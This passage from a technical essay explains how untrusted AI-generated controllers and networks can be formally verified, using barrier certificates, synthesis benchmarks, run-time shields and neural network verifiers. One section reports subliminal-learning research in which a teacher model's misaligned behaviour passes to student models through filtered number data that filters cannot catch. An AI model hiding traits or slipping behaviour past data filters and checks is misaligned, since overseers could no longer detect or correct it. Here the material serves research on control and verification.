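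A Lyapunov function V certifies stability rather than safety. It is zero at the target state, x = 0, and positive everywhere else. If V never rises as the system runs, a system that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction is one such function. If V falls at every state except the target, the system also converges to the target. This stricter condition is ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x), and V(f(x)) < V(x) for a discrete-time system xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ).

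With no disturbance, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for the one-variable controller, because x' = 0.5x and V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With disturbances, no controller can hold the machine exactly at zero. But |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| when |x| > 0.2, so the machine approaches the range |x| ≤ 0.2.

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists contraction metrics as a third common type of certificate. Contraction metrics extend Lyapunov functions to systems that must follow a moving target.

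In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of the British research programme mentioned earlier, Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the canonical example of a certificate that is far easier to check than to find. The checker only has to prove a few inequalities about states, without simulating the system's path over time. The usual way to find the function is to choose a form, such as a polynomial of degree four, and have an optimization program look for the coefficients. Taheri and colleagues note that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables. They also note that whether a system is safe is undecidable even for some simple systems, so no method can always answer the question.

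### Certificates from language models

An untrusted model can supply the controller, the certificate or both. If it supplies only a controller, the checker must find a certificate itself. If it supplies only a certificate, this may be a control barrier function. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that such a function certifies that a suitable controller exists. Trusted software must then choose a suitable action at every step. If the model supplies both, the checker only has to prove inequalities about one fixed controller.

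Taheri and colleagues tried this on 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which needed a controller as well as a certificate. Their program first gave the language model a similar problem that it had already solved, if there was one. It then tested the model's proposal on 5,000 sample points and, if the proposal passed, used SMT solvers to search for counterexamples. When a check failed, the program sent the model the violated condition and any counterexample. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems from a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 17 and 46, respectively.

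Some of these successes are weaker than they look because the program replaced functions the solver could not handle, such as sine, with polynomial approximations. A proof about the approximation doesn't cover the original system unless somebody also bounds the error.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, kept the original conditions and sent the hard ones to Lean. One of their systems has two variables, each with a control input between −1 and 1:

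dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Its barrier, with the sign changed to match the definition above, was B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. That left four things to prove.

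1. The inputs stay within their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) is never larger than 1/2.
2. B is zero or negative at every starting state. Its largest value there is 0.36 − 1.
3. B is positive throughout the unsafe disc. The nearest point of the disc is about 1.83 from the origin, well outside the circle.
4. B is falling everywhere on the circle.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The cosine made the last one harder. Two solvers did not support it, another required the variables to have finite bounds, and the only one that could accept the question ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, which accepted its third attempt. On the circle, the rate of change of B is

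−2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The first two terms sum to at most −1, because neither x₁² nor x₂² can exceed 1 on the circle. The third term is at most 0.7, because x₁x₂ is at most 1/2. The last term is never positive. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3, so no path can cross the circle outwards.

Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems, or 77 per cent. The model's first proposal was enough for 63 of them. Their method verified 66 of the 80 examples from the literature, but only 15 of the 25 that they had made harder or built themselves. It verified 57 systems with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone, so it needed both to reach 81. The solvers usually took seconds and Lean proofs took minutes, but the solvers could not resolve many systems that contain functions such as cosine.

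Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. The tools certified 19 systems, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Some of the tools had allowed a small numerical tolerance or left out a region around the target. *LLM2Cert* verified 40 of the same 51 systems. These are good results for small systems written as explicit equations. Controllers that contain neural networks need other methods, because a solver must also account for the network's calculations.

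### Controllers as winning strategies

Many controllers respond to events instead of continuous quantities. A lift controller reacts to button presses, and a circuit called an arbiter decides which device on a chip may use a shared connection. In reactive synthesis, a person writes a specification for such a controller, and an algorithm constructs the controller from it.

Specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p is true at every step, F p that it is true now or at some later step, and X p that it is true at the next step. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the example G(r ↔ X g), where r is a request and g is a grant. At each step after the first, the controller must grant if a request arrived at the previous step, and must not grant otherwise.

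The algorithm treats this as a game between the controller and its environment. The environment is an opponent because the controller must handle every possible sequence of inputs. At each step the environment sets the inputs and then the controller sets the outputs. The game goes on forever, and the controller wins if the whole sequence satisfies the formula. A winning strategy serves as the controller. Here, one such strategy is to store whether a request arrived at the previous step, which takes one bit of memory.

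For some specifications, the controller has no winning strategy. If we reverse the example to G(g ↔ X r), the controller must grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. The environment can see the controller's output first, then send a request if the controller did not grant and withhold it if the controller did. This strategy proves that no controller can meet the specification.

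The algorithm can take an extremely long time to run. It translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that keeps track of what the formula still requires. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes two translations, the second of which makes the automaton deterministic, so that every history leads to a single state. Each translation can increase the size exponentially, so the result can grow roughly as 2^(2^n) in the length n of the formula, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. The problem is complete for the complexity class 2-EXPTIME, so any algorithm that solves it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

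Bloem and colleagues reduced the cost by restricting the specification to a form called GR(1), for generalized reactivity of rank 1:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

GF p means that p keeps becoming true, however long the system runs. The formula requires the controller to keep achieving the goals q₁ to qₙ if the environment keeps meeting the assumptions p₁ to pₘ. For a warehouse robot, one assumption might be that the aisle keeps becoming clear, and one goal might be that the robot keeps delivering parcels. The specification can also include rules about starting states and legal moves.

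Solving a GR(1) game takes a number of steps that grows as mnN², where N is the number of states and each step operates on whole sets of states. N can be exponential in the number of true-or-false variables. Even so, *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) notes that the complexity falls from doubly to singly exponential. Bloem and colleagues used the method to synthesize an arbiter for a widely used industrial bus. Earlier work had covered only toy examples such as a lift or a set of traffic lights.

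GR(1) can't express every LTL property. Like any specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the goals hold", a GR(1) specification is true when an assumption is false. The warehouse robot could therefore win the game by parking in the aisle, because the aisle would never be clear again and the robot would no longer have to deliver anything.

### Language models in the synthesis competition

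The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, compares tools on a public collection of LTL problems. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on these problems and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of the 433 problems already known to have a solution, with a medium reasoning budget and no feedback. GPT-5 solved 229. The conventional tool ltlsynt, which won the 2025 competition, solved 396 and took less than five seconds on average.

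*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested two newer models on all 1,586 problems, with the largest reasoning budgets available. The models wrote their controllers in Verilog, a hardware design language. If a problem had no solution, the model had to write the environment's winning strategy instead. Each answer then went to a model checker, which either proves that every run of a design satisfies a formula or returns a counterexample, a run that doesn't. If the checker found a counterexample, the model could retry up to twice.

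| System | Solved at the first attempt | Solved after up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | not applicable |
| SemML | 1,295 | not applicable |

The counterexamples helped, but GPT-5.5 beat the conventional tools even without them. Reasoning helped much more, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems with it switched off.

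The conventional tools have also improved. Křetínský and colleagues report that SemML 2.0 produced controllers or proofs of impossibility for 1,375 of 1,585 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. That reduces GPT-5.5's lead from 170 problems to about 90. All four tools in their comparison solved 924 problems, more than half of the collection, in under ten seconds, so the lead comes from the few hundred hard ones.

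One of the competition's problems shows why a language model can sometimes do better than conventional tools. The controller serves 27 clients and must send a signal once every client has reported since the last signal. It has to remember which clients have reported, and there are about 134 million possible combinations. An algorithm that builds a separate state for each combination must solve a very large game. The Verilog solution is 18 lines long and stores one bit per client. *Natural Synthesis* includes 57 families of problems like this one. At the largest sizes in the competition, the best conventional tools solved 19 of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 38.

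Checking a controller is not always faster than synthesizing it. Egolf and colleagues ran a model checker on the 396 controllers from ltlsynt, with a limit of ten minutes each. It confirmed only 354 and ran out of time on the other 42. A model checker given only a controller has to work out why the controller is correct, so it would have less to do if the generator also supplied an invariant.

The models also tried to produce designs that work for any number of clients. No algorithm can verify every such design, so the checks covered only particular numbers of clients. Gemini's designs passed these checks for about 38 of the 57 families, but they could still fail for other numbers.

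### Run-time shields

Engineers can place a shield between the controller and the system instead of verifying the controller. Like the mediator for device drivers described earlier, a shield blocks unsafe actions as the system runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two kinds. A post-shield checks each action the controller chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from.

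In the one-variable example, an action is safe if the next value stays within the range for every disturbance, which means |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. At x = 0.905, any u between −1.986 and −0.186 is safe. A post-shield would block the faulty controller's +0.5 and might substitute −0.7x, or about −0.63.

A shield usually has to check more than one step ahead. Suppose the machine's motor is weak, so that u must be between −0.2 and 0.2. The state x = 0.6 is then dangerous even though it is inside the safe range, because a disturbance of 0.1 at every step drives x past 1 after nine steps, even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can.

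An algorithm can find the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. It marks every state from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance leads to a state already marked, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. Here the first pass marks every state with |x| above about 0.917, the second every state with |x| above 0.847, and the thresholds of later passes approach 0.5. The remaining states, |x| ≤ 0.5, form the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep the machine inside it.

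The winning region is an invariant, so it can also serve as a certificate. If an untrusted generator supplied it, a checker would only have to confirm that every state in the region has an action that keeps the system in the region under every disturbance.

For a model with finitely many states, search time is proportional to the model's size. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports shields for models with billions of states, but realistic systems may need far more states. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends shields to robots whose positions and actions vary continuously.

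Sometimes no controller can rule out an accident, so the shield can only limit its probability. One common rule allows an action if the controller could still keep the risk over the next few steps below a threshold. The total risk can still exceed that threshold, because the rule is applied afresh at each step and ignores the risk already taken. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and a drone can take a shortcut with an 8 per cent risk of a crash. The shield allows the shortcut because the drone could fly safely afterwards, and it can allow another at the next step. A drone that took four such shortcuts would have about a 28 per cent chance of crashing.

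In one simulation from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to learn to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, even during training, and learned much faster than an unshielded one. In a windy simulation, however, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour, so strict safety can reduce performance. A shield, like a proof, depends on an accurate model of the environment.

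### Accepting several actions at once

A shield needs a safe alternative whenever it blocks an action, and finding a good one can be slow. For example, an electricity company may have a trusted optimization program that decides which power stations to run, but may not want to wait for it at every step. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes certificate-gated prefix acceptance, in which an untrusted model drafts several actions at a time and the system calls the trusted program only when the draft fails a check.

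1. The untrusted model proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A trusted verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first action that would break a constraint.
3. A second check compares costs. Let V(s) be the estimated cost of finishing the task from state s if the trusted program makes every remaining decision. If the first k actions cost g and lead from s to s', the controller may accept them only if g + V(s') ≤ V(s) + τ|V(s)|, where τ is a tolerance.
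4. The controller carries out the longest opening part of the sequence, or prefix, that passes both checks. If none passes, the trusted program chooses one action.

Suppose V(s) = 100 and τ = 0.04, so the limit is 104. If the first three actions cost 30 and leave an estimated cost of 72, the total is 102, so the controller can accept them. If adding the fourth action brings the total to 107, the controller stops after three.

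The cost check also limits the total loss. Each accepted prefix costs at most V(s) − V(s') plus its tolerance. When we add up these bounds, the intermediate values of V cancel, so the total cost is at most the cost of using the trusted program throughout, plus the tolerances and any extra cost from the trusted program's own corrections. If V is an estimate with error at most ε, each accepted prefix can cost up to (2 + τ)ε more. A bad estimate can waste money, but it can't cause a constraint violation, because the verifier in step 2 doesn't use V.

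Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on controlling a household battery, using six language models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Two of the models broke constraints in 98 and 100 per cent of trials when they controlled the battery directly. With the checks in place, none of the six caused a violation. Costs were 2 to 9 per cent higher than with the trusted program alone, but the controller called that program 53 to 70 per cent less often.

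The larger test was to decide which power stations to run over 48 steps. An eight-billion-parameter model with no special training made the process 2.96 times as fast on average, with costs 2.1 per cent higher and no violations. The speedup varied widely between trials, and the total time for all 50 fell by about half. Zhou and colleagues also wrote an attacker that knew how every check worked and tried to cause violations. It caused none, but the controller had to call the trusted program at every step and saved no time.

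The safety guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the trusted program can find a permitted action in every state the system reaches. This excludes states like x = 0.6 with the weak motor, where no violation has occurred yet but one may already be unavoidable. The second is that the current state and action exactly determine the next state. In the one-variable example, disturbances could move the machine up to 0.54 from its predicted position after four steps without correction. To allow for this, a verifier would have to reject any four-step plan predicted to end more than about 0.46 from zero.

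## What can be guaranteed when the narrow agent is a neural network?

Some controllers are too complicated to write down as a formula, so engineers train a neural network instead. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

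A specification for a network N usually has this form:

*For every x in the region X, N(x) is in the set Y.*

If the network steers a drone, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and Y might contain every output that advises a sharp right turn.

A network of this kind has no loops, which makes it simpler than most programs in one respect. But someone writing a program to be proved correct can choose an algorithm with a simple invariant and prove a lemma about each function. Training instead produces thousands or millions of weights without specifying what each unit should do, so the verifier has to analyse the network as a whole. Proof assistants handle this much data poorly, and Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in one may crash it.

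### Bounds, relaxations and splitting

A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x, because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires that the output never exceed 1. The network meets this specification, but a verifier has to prove that without trying every x.

The quickest method is to calculate an interval for each unit's output from the intervals of its inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once. The first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1.

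Splitting the range at 0 removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same argument with the units exchanged covers the range from −1 to 0. The two cases prove that the maximum is 1.

A tighter relaxation, meaning a better approximation that still contains every true value, can avoid the split. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then relu(z) is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

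relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels and the total is exactly 1. The approximation is still loose elsewhere: at x = 0 it allows any output from 0 to 1, although the true output is 0. In a larger network, this error would carry over into later layers.

The best verifiers combine bounds and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the specification. If they don't, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem into two smaller cases and repeats the process on each. It can split the range of a network input or split on the sign of a unit's input. Only unstable units, whose inputs could have either sign, need splitting.

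The number of cases can double with each split. For example, the sum |x₁| + … + |xₖ|, with every input between −1 and 1, has a maximum of k, but interval bounds give 2k. Splitting an input at 0 lowers the bound by 1 in each resulting case, so interval bounds prove the true maximum only after the verifier has split every input. That makes 2^k cases, or more than a billion for k = 30. The straight-line bounds prove this result without any splits. In general, however, k unstable units have up to 2^k combinations of on and off, and a verifier may have to examine a large share of them.

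### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn a set of clauses, like the four in the first section, into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause x ∨ y becomes

1 − relu(1 − x − y),

which is 0 if both variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. For ¬x, the network uses 1 − x. A final unit adds up the clauses. With four clauses, some input brings the total to 4 exactly when some assignment makes all four true.

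This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. Setting x = y = 1/2 would give a total of 4 for the four clauses in the first section, even though no assignment satisfies all four. The construction therefore needs extra units that rule out values between 0 and 1.

Deciding whether a network has a violating input is NP-complete. We can check a violating input quickly by running the network on it. But a fast way to find one whenever one exists would also give us a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found such a method.

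*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, because each choice of which units are on and which are off leaves only linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly.

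As with clauses, no known format guarantees a short certificate that no violating input exists. An untrusted generator may therefore produce a safe network but have no practical way to prove that it is safe.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for these methods is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

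Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a fault in encounters that weren't simulated.

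Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex, an SMT solver they built to handle relu units directly. One property requires the networks never to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours. A network with 300 relu units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off units, but after Reluplex split about a tenth of the units into on and off cases, the bounds often determined whether the rest were on or off.

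Other properties were harder to verify. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks and timed out on four others. For a different property, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property failed on 35 networks because the specification was wrong. It said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. But the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and on reflection that preference was acceptable.

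Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. To prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, we also need an environment model that describes how both aircraft move. We can then combine the network, the environment model and a barrier certificate or Lyapunov function into one larger network, and have the verifier check the conditions from the previous section.

### Present sizes and time limits

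Developers of these verifiers compete each year on standard problems and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a proof or a counterexample, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

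| Benchmark | Weights and constants per network | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

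A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the VGG16 problems, the verifier must determine whether slight changes to one photograph can alter its label, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. Most units are then stable, so few need to be split. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than relu. The ACAS Xu and drone problems cover large regions of possible situations, which is closer to what a controller needs, but their networks have only five or six inputs.

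The drone benchmark also simplifies the drone by modeling its motion with a small trained network, which only approximates the usual equations of flight.

A verdict from one of these tools is less trustworthy than a proof that a small checker has accepted. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organizers can test a claimed violation by running the network, but they can refute a false claim that a property holds only if somebody finds a counterexample.

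On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, far more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed images with known counterexamples, so the competition had almost no way to catch a false proof there. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that other programs can check. Until then, the verifier is part of the trusted computing base, though it is often a large program that changes quickly and an AI model may have written it. Two people built Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organizers found no wrong answers.

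Most verifiers also analyse an idealized version of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing techniques can't certify that the software running the network is free of faults.

### The accuracy cost of certified training

Engineers can train a network to be easy to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's output for a small region around each example, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within those bounds gives the right answer.

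Training a network to be verifiable makes a large difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods when every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. A network trained only to resist attacks recognized 99.47 per cent of the unaltered digits and withstood almost every attack in the tests, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with interval bounds recognized 98.87 per cent of the unaltered digits, 0.6 percentage points fewer, and the verifier certified 98.26 per cent.

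The penalty is much larger for photographs. The following figures from Ladner and colleagues are for networks trained with a more recent method. An image counts as certified only if the network labels it correctly and the verifier proves that no permitted change would alter the label.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
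| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Protecting against a change of 8/255, which is hard for a person to see, lowers this accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points. A larger network does not necessarily help. For the 2/255 limit, a wider version was correct on 85.37 per cent of images, but the verifier certified only 60.28 per cent and ran out of time on another 14.33 per cent.

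A certified percentage describes only the test images. Checking whether the network's answer on a new image is stable requires running the verifier on that image, and a stable answer may still be wrong.

### Turning a network into a decision tree or program

Another approach trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and deploys only the simpler model. A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "is the ball more than 10 pixels to the left?", that ends in an action. All inputs that reach the same end point lead to the same action, so a verifier can treat each end point as one case. A tree with 500 end points has 500 cases, whereas a network with 500 unstable units has up to 2^500.

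VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), extracts a tree from a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, outlines the procedure:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network itself is in control.
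2. Label each state with the action the network would have chosen, and add it to the collection from earlier rounds.
3. Sample from the collection, giving more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the network's estimate of the reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if the first action is a. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a cart. When the pole is upright, the best action might be worth 100 and the worst 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, the best action might still be worth 100 but the worst only 20, so the weight is 80. The tree therefore learns mostly from states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

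Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for pole balancing and two versions of the video game Pong, and each tree scored as well as the network it imitated. They proved that the tree for a simplified Pong never loses and that the pole-balancing tree is stable. The network is another untrusted generator, but the proofs are about the trees, so they hold even if a tree copies its network poorly.

The method suits small problems. The Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, not as images. In a real system, another network may have to extract these numbers from camera images, and the proof about the tree doesn't cover that network.

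Trees can also grow large. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people can't follow a deep tree's calculations, even though each decision follows an exact rule. A verifier can still check such a tree, but a person reading it would be unlikely to notice that the specification had left something out.

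Programmatic reinforcement learning searches for a short program instead of a tree. Some of these methods need no teacher network, but someone must design suitable building blocks for the programs.

Researchers have also tried to extract a program from a network's internal workings. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a method called MIPS, which looks for whole numbers or true-or-false values in the internal states of small networks and then searches for formulas that connect them. They tried it on 62 simple algorithmic tasks that networks can learn, such as adding binary numbers, and it recovered working programs for 32.

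### What a student can inherit from its teacher

VIPER is a form of distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. A large general model could likewise teach a narrow network by generating its training data. People might hope to make this safe by removing anything suspicious from the data.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can fail. They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. In the fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), this copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

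Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on numbers this teacher generated gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with ordinary teachers. Another student was trained on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after filters had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. It gave misaligned answers to about 8 per cent of neutral questions.

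The effect usually required teacher and student to start from the same model, and a theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs depend on the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is

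Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If Δ was a step towards loving owls, the student takes a step that way too. This argument covers only one small step from a shared starting point, and real training takes many.

The effect also appears in a network small enough to be a narrow agent. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a second network, the student, to match only the extra outputs on images of random noise. If the student had started from the same initial weights as the first network, it could recognize digits with high accuracy, even though it had not been trained on any images of them.

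Later experiments with language models have given mixed results. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen, found it weaker in Gemma and saw almost none in Ministral. In Qwen, one teacher's numbers raised the rate at which the student named Donald Trump from 0.06 to 78 per cent. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly. A simple statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a filter would have had little basis for removing them. Shortening the numbers from three digits to one made the effect stronger, so restricting a teacher's vocabulary is not a dependable defence.

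Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, one Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none.

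These results suggest that the effect does not reliably pass on a trait, but they don't rule out that it could. OpenAI has not published how it trains the customized models in which the effect was strongest, and the digit experiment did not use LoRA.

A proof about the student holds whatever the teacher was like, but a trait inherited from the teacher can still affect how the student behaves on inputs outside the verified region, or wherever the specification leaves a choice open. Ordinary testing can't rule this out, because theoretical results show that a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

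The theorem depends on the student and teacher sharing starting weights, so it does not apply to a student trained from fresh weights. Fresh weights may not be a complete defence for language models, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. A decision tree has no starting weights, so the theorem does not apply to it either. But the tree will still copy any harmful action the teacher takes in the training data, unless the specification forbids that action.

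## Does the guarantee survive compilation and deployment?

Most of the proofs described so far are about source code, the text that a programmer or a model writes. Before a processor can run it, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, a linker joins these to library code, and the operating system loads the result into memory. If the compiler mistranslates one line, the proof is still valid for the source code, but the running program may behave differently.

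Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that compiler errors matter most to the most careful developers, those who prove their source code correct instead of testing it. Tests run the compiled program, so they have some chance of exposing the compiler's mistakes, which a proof about the source code cannot do.

### What a correct compiler preserves

Let P be the source program and Q the compiled program, and write P ⇓ B if P can run with observable behaviour B. In CompCert, the verified C compiler that Leroy describes, a behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Programmers call this undefined behaviour. The semantic-preservation theorem is:

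*If P cannot go wrong, then for every B, Q ⇓ B implies P ⇓ B.*

Everything the compiled program can do is therefore something the source program was allowed to do, but the source program may also allow behaviors that the compiled program never shows. In C, for example, f() + g() may call either function first, and the compiler picks an order.

It follows that if P satisfies a specification S about observable behaviour, so does Q. But the proof about P must also show that P never goes wrong, because otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing about Q. The theorem also doesn't cover anything B leaves out, such as how long the program takes to run, which can leak secrets.

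### A proof for deleting one line

Compiler writers usually prove this theorem by simulation, which means matching each step of the original program with steps of the new one. Take a program with a useless first line:

```
1: t := a * b
2: t := a + 1
3: return t
```

An optimizer replaces line 1 with an instruction that does nothing. To prove this change safe, we need a relation between the states of the two programs that holds at every step. Requiring all variables to be equal is too strict, because if a = 3, b = 4 and t starts at 0, then after line 1 t is 12 in the original program and still 0 in the optimized one.

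Leroy's proof of a similar step in CompCert compares only live variables. A variable is live if the program may still read its current value before overwriting it. Two states match if both programs are at the same line and agree on every variable that is live there.

- Start: both programs have the same inputs, so their states match.
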